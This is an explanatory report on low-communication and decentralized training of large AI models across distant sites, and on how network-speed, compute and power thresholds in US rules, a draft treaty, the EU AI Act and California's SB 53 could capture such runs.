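| 16 bits, every 100 steps | 4.1 days | 2,350 | 27 years |
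| 4 bits, every 100 steps | 1 day | 2,350 | 6.7 years |
| 4 bits, every 500 steps | 1 day | 470 | 1.3 years |
| 0.22 bits, every 30 steps | 41 minutes | 7,800 | 220 days |

Synchronizing less often saves more than any other single method. Combined with sparse updates, it shortens uploads by a factor of almost 9,000, although either method may reduce the model's quality.

Training during the uploads helps little at this link speed. With 20-second steps, all the computing takes 54 days, so overlapping it with the uploads shortens the run from about 275 days to 220. Overlap would help more on a connection about four times as fast, where uploading and computing would take equally long.

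Downloads may then become the bottleneck. With 20 participants, each downloads 19 updates per round, a total of 2.8 terabits. This takes an hour and a half at 500 Mbit/s, more than twice as long as the upload.

A group could in principle train a model of this size over fast home connections in a year or two if every home had about 2,000 data center chips, as the 20-second steps assume. A participant with one graphics card would need tens of thousands of seconds per step, and the card could not hold the model.

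### Memory, chips and power

A replica of DeepSeek-V3, including the optimizer's running averages, takes up 4 terabytes of memory at 16 bits per number, not counting the memory used for the text. It fits in one of Microsoft's new server racks, which has more than 14 terabytes. Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model would need 432 terabytes, or about 31 of these racks, and the smallest of the 23 sites would have around 1,530 of them.

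Memory is a much tighter limit for volunteers, since a graphics card with 32 gigabytes holds less than 1% of DeepSeek-V3. Pluralis Research avoids this limit with pipeline parallelism, in which each computer holds only some of the layers, and it compresses the intermediate results by up to 100 times. It has trained an 8B model this way, along with a 7.5B model on volunteers' computers.

Internet-based projects have much less computing power than the frontier companies. Templar, which trained Covenant-72B, was the largest active network Epoch AI found in December 2025. It achieved 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than a leading site at the time and almost 1,000 times less than Colossus 2 now. Colossus 2 could perform all the arithmetic in Covenant-72B's training in about nine minutes.

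Matching Colossus 2 would take about 200,000 participants like those in Covenant-72B, each with eight B200 chips. That run used at most 20 at once, and the largest test of model quality had 96 replicas. No one knows whether a method like this can usefully combine so many replicas, even if every participant has a fast enough connection.

The gap in total training compute is similar. Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet-based runs before Covenant-72B used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. The compute used in such runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At those rates, internet-based runs would catch up in five and a half years.

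Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, and bases its guess on two precedents:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In 100 days, a network that fast could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a model like GPT-4 or Llama 3.
- The Bitcoin network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI site of roughly one gigawatt.

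It concludes from these that internet-based networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The Bitcoin comparison is generous, because miners earn money directly from their machines, whereas participants in a training run depend on someone valuing the finished model.

A fast link between sites does not speed up the connections among the chips within each site. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated in 2024 that these connections would make training runs limited to three months inefficient above 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Colossus 2 could perform about a third of that many operations in the same time. The limit depends on the hardware available and on how fast batches can grow. With a more optimistic rule for batch size, Epoch AI's estimate rises to 3 × 10³⁰ operations.

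Epoch AI now puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so two sites like Colossus 2 would cost about $95 billion. Burying a cable over the 700 miles between Microsoft's two sites would cost far less, around $60 million at Epoch AI's price per kilometer. Electricity for the sites is harder to get than the link. The gas plant with the most spare capacity in Epoch AI's study could supply about 800 megawatts, well short of what Colossus 2 draws, and new grid connections of more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process.

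## Rules that define a training cluster by its network

A few of the rules and proposals for overseeing AI computing clusters define a cluster partly by how fast its machines exchange data. Those speed thresholds made sense when machines had to exchange gradients at every step. Sites that synchronize every 100 steps can often train one model over slower links, so a speed threshold no longer identifies which sites can work together.

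### Why regulators look at clusters

To oversee a training run, a government has to know about it, preferably before it ends. The hardware is easier to notice than the software. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that data centers with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that many are already publicly known.

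In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could oversee computing power, estimate that only around a dozen companies have enough of it for frontier models.

A network clause is a simple test of whether a group of chips could train one model together. Counting chips alone would not identify a training cluster, because a cloud company may own hundreds of thousands of chips in many cities, all working for unrelated customers.

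### The US definitions of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The text in the Federal Register (2023) set three conditions, and a cluster had to meet all of them:

- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through other machines;
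- it had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

The last condition corresponds to about 51,000 H100 chips if they use 8-bit arithmetic, or 101,000 if they use 16-bit. The order did not specify which precision to count. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of this size would take about 29 days to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the order's separate threshold for reporting a model.

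In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024) that kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the network speed to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

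Neither document includes a reason for its network speed requirement. The clause was probably meant to exclude large collections of ordinary servers, which can have a lot of combined computing power but exchange little data. The requirement may have been raised to 300 Gbit/s because networks in ordinary data centers had become faster. Machines inside an AI site can have connections of up to 800 Gbit/s, so such a site would have met either requirement.

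In the 2024 proposal, dropping the co-location requirement would have allowed several linked sites to count as one cluster, but the higher speed threshold would have excluded more links. The proposal does not specify whether "data center networking" includes a cable between cities, or whether 300 Gbit/s refers to each machine's connection or to a site's whole link. The comparisons below assume that the term includes long-distance cables and that 300 Gbit/s refers to the whole link.

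President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and with it the basis for the proposed rule.

### The 25 Gbit/s clause in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their draft treaty would require countries to put every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. A cluster is covered if it has more computing power or more chip memory than 16 H100s, a size threshold more than 6,000 times lower than the US one.

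Chips count as networked if any one of three conditions holds:

- they are in the same place;
- the bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
- they are "networked to perform workloads together."

Scher and colleagues say they chose 25 Gbit/s so that ordinary people would not exceed the limit by accident, since internet connections outside data centers are slower. The size limit has a similar purpose. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

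Published internet-based runs have used less than 25 Gbit/s per site. INTELLECT-1's international groups achieved effective speeds of about 0.3 Gbit/s, and Covenant-72B apparently needed about 4 Gbit/s. The speed clause alone could therefore miss such a group, but the treaty adds up the bandwidth of all the connections, so a large group could exceed the limit even if each link were slow. The third condition also covers machines that train a model together at any speed. The definition therefore still covers groups with slow links, but inspectors have to find out what the machines are doing because they can't determine this from connection speed.

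MIRI revised the definition because of low-communication training. An earlier draft, *Article II* on the If Anyone Builds It website, has the 25 Gbit/s clause but no memory limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit as a response to research on distributed training. Unlike a speed threshold, a memory limit applies however often the machines synchronize.

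| Definition | Status | Same location required? | Network speed | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | In force October 2023 to January 2025 | Yes | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Commerce Department rule | Proposed September 2024 | No | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Draft treaty | Proposal by researchers | No | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, or any speed if the chips work together | More than 16 H100s in computing power or memory |

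### Required speeds compared with the thresholds

The next table uses the formula for W to compare the thresholds with what large sites need. It assumes two equal sites that each just reach the US threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. The other assumptions are the same as for Colossus 2, including chips that run at 30% of their peak speed, 64 million tokens per site per step and full overlap.

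| Steps per round | Dense, 16 bits | Dense, 4 bits | Mixture of experts, 16 bits | Mixture of experts, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 Gbit/s | 313 Gbit/s | 25,000 Gbit/s | 6,250 Gbit/s |
| 100 | 12.5 Gbit/s | 3.1 Gbit/s | 250 Gbit/s | 63 Gbit/s |
| 500 | 2.5 Gbit/s | 0.6 Gbit/s | 50 Gbit/s | 12.5 Gbit/s |

Sites that synchronize at every step need more bandwidth than any of the three thresholds. At 100 steps per round, the dense model needs less than all three. The mixture of experts at 16 bits needs bandwidth between the two US thresholds, so the same pair of sites could count as one cluster at a threshold of 100 Gbit/s but not at 300 Gbit/s.

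At 16 bits and 100 steps per round, the dense model needs 238 Gbit/s for 95% utilization if the sites stop computing during the transfer, compared with 12.5 Gbit/s if they keep computing. A change in the training software can therefore move the required bandwidth across a legal threshold, even with the same chips and model.

Larger sites need faster links. Two sites like Colossus 2 would need 365 Gbit/s for the dense model at 16 bits and 100 steps per round, which is above all three thresholds. At 4 bits, they would need only 91 Gbit/s. If the threshold were low enough to catch every case, any business with a good internet connection would meet the speed requirement, and the definition would depend entirely on the amount of computing power.

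### Several large sites under one company

Low-communication training makes little difference to a rule that already covers each site separately. Colossus 2 has about 29 times the threshold for peak computing power in the US definitions. Even the smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt network would have a peak of 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second, almost six times the threshold.

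Under the executive order, the owner would have had to report all 23 sites. The speed of the links between them would not have mattered, because the order defined a cluster within a single data center. A regulator would have known each site's location and computing power, but not necessarily that the sites were training one model. The regulator could have added up the owner's reports to get an upper limit on the computing power available for a single run.

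One part of the order depended more on how a training run was divided. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. Until the department set its own criteria, a model counted only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and used a cluster that met the 2023 definition. It was unclear whether a run across two data centers met the second condition. The separate rule for companies developing their own models had no network condition.

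Under the 2024 proposal, a link's actual speed could have mattered more than the speed that training requires. Meta's connections between regions, for example, are more than 50,000 times as fast as the proposed threshold. Such networks would exceed the threshold even if training used only a small part of their capacity.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call training *distributed* when one organization coordinates sites that are far apart. They expect it to help the leading companies get around limits on electricity and strengthen their position. A regulator's main task in this case is to work out which sites belong together, since the companies and their buildings remain easy to identify.

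### Many small sites

Kryś and colleagues define *decentralized* training as training in which many participants contribute computers and no central organization coordinates the run. Completed projects only partly fit this definition. INTELLECT-1, for example, had many contributors, but Prime Intellect organized it. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training system had become fully decentralized by 2025, though some developers were aiming for it.

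Kryś and colleagues describe four risks:

- More groups could develop powerful models, including groups without a large data center.
- Governments might not notice a run that no large facility hosts.
- Nobody might be able to shut down a model that runs on a network without a central operator.
- A developer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size, which they call *compute structuring*.

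They also see benefits, such as training on private data without collecting it in one place and giving more people a share in the technology. They take no position on whether the trend is good or bad overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay far behind the frontier and society can build adequate defenses.

How serious these risks are depends on how large such a run can get. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible, because every connection that data passes through adds a delay and the internet is too slow and unreliable for the amounts of data involved.

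Delay matters little when sites synchronize rarely, but ordinary internet connections are still too slow for sites like Colossus 2.

In Epoch AI's later study, Jaime Sevilla is more optimistic about bandwidth. He expects a combination of existing methods to allow much larger runs over the internet, though with some loss of quality. He considers computing power the harder problem. He estimates that the world has AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and that the largest data centers each hold less than 2% of that total. Many chips may be idle at any time, but a project would have to persuade their owners to contribute them. He doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough to reach the frontier this decade.

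Erdil and Sevilla therefore agree that ordinary internet-based networks won't reach the frontier in the near future, but for different reasons. Sevilla's reason, the number of chips required, matters more for policy. A better compression method could remove a bandwidth obstacle within months, whereas gathering hundreds of thousands of chips takes money and time, and chip sales leave records.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to argue that slow links alone do not prevent large training runs, and recommends that regulators track chips.

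The most skeptical position cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is Mueller's. He argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require control over all distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper itself warns that the ability to detect frontier training runs physically could erode within a decade. Mueller's argument is strongest for small models, which many kinds of computers can train, and weaker at the frontier, where developers need very large numbers of specialized chips.

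Heim and Pilz think fears about hidden training are overstated. They argue that each data center in a frontier run would still be too large to keep secret, and that the fiber between sites would require visible construction. Their argument about size fits the figures for frontier sites, but the one about fiber is weaker for sites that synchronize rarely, since they may be able to lease enough capacity on existing cables.

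### Reinforcement learning needs even less communication

These speeds are all for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then often use *reinforcement learning*, where the model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes the better answers more likely.

Sites can divide this work unevenly. Most only generate answers, so they periodically download the model's current weights and send back text. They calculate no gradients, so they have no outer gradients to exchange. Their copy of the model can be a few steps out of date, which lets them keep working while the next version arrives.

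Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with more than 800 contributing machines. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated answers used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. A rule that defines a training cluster by its network speed might cover only the machines that updated the model.

If generating answers takes most of the computing power, the total compute that a rule measures also depends heavily on whether the rule counts that generation as training. Transformer reports that Erdil considers the effects of the shift toward generating answers still highly uncertain.

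### Rules that count total training compute

Other laws set thresholds for the total number of operations used to train a model, and Rahman lists two that are in force. The EU AI Act requires developers to safety-test general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior. California's SB 53 requires developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report incidents, and violations can cost up to $1 million.

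The EU and California thresholds are based on total training operations, so the number of sites does not matter. Training Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold and below California's whether one site processes all the text or ten sites process a tenth each.

Splitting a run across many separate sites may even bring it closer to a threshold, because the developer may have to perform more operations to reach the same quality, and all of them count toward the threshold.

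Internet-based projects could reach these thresholds long before they match the largest training runs. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, one twenty-first of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the largest internet-based runs keep growing about 20-fold per year, one would pass the EU threshold about a year after Covenant-72B and 10²⁶ operations less than a year later. Epoch AI thinks such growth could continue for three to six years. The laws would apply to those runs, but regulators might have trouble identifying who is responsible if thousands of people contributed computers.

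The draft treaty also sets limits based on total compute. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Covenant-72B would have needed approval regardless of its participants' connection speeds.

### What rules can rest on instead

**Chips.** Low-communication training changes how developers can connect chips but does not reduce the number they need, so Kryś and colleagues think export controls on chips remain useful. Production is also concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. However, China's own supply chain is growing. A register that starts with new chips would also miss the millions already in use, so the draft treaty would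 require countries to locate existing chips as well.

Network limits may still be useful inside a monitored site. The draft treaty would let inspectors restrict the bandwidth between chips so that they could run existing models but not train new ones. Chips that share one large replica exchange data at every layer, so a limit on their connections would slow training even if the replicas rarely synchronized. Kryś and colleagues suggest for similar reasons that export controls could cover the networking equipment inside each machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a warning that the value of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable," since large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth, but that saving applies to the traffic between replicas.

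Several recent US texts define data centers by their electricity use. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order from July 2025, covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* has one category for data centers of 10 to 100 megawatts and another for larger ones. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would require operators to report their electricity and water use.

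These texts deal with permits, taxes and resources rather than the oversight of AI models. *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026) told a Senate committee that the policy debate often concentrates on electricity and water, although data centers also depend on fiber networks. Still, power thresholds could identify large AI sites. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a site with the 10²⁰ operations per second in the US definitions would draw about 43 megawatts. A fixed megawatt threshold would miss small sites, and regulators would have to update it because it would allow more computing power each year as chips become more efficient.

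**Ownership.** A rule could count all the computing power that one company owns or rents, wherever the chips are. Regulators would then not need to decide whether two sites form one cluster. Heim and Pilz point out that governments could track chip purchases by the few companies large enough to matter, and that cloud companies already collect data on how much computing each customer uses. Sharing this data would help cloud companies detect a training run that a customer had split among them. Kryś and colleagues agree that detection would be difficult without such sharing, and warn that work on customer checks is progressing too slowly.

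A threshold based on total training operations applies to the model directly, but a regulator needs records from the developer or the cloud company to check it. It also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would no longer cover it.
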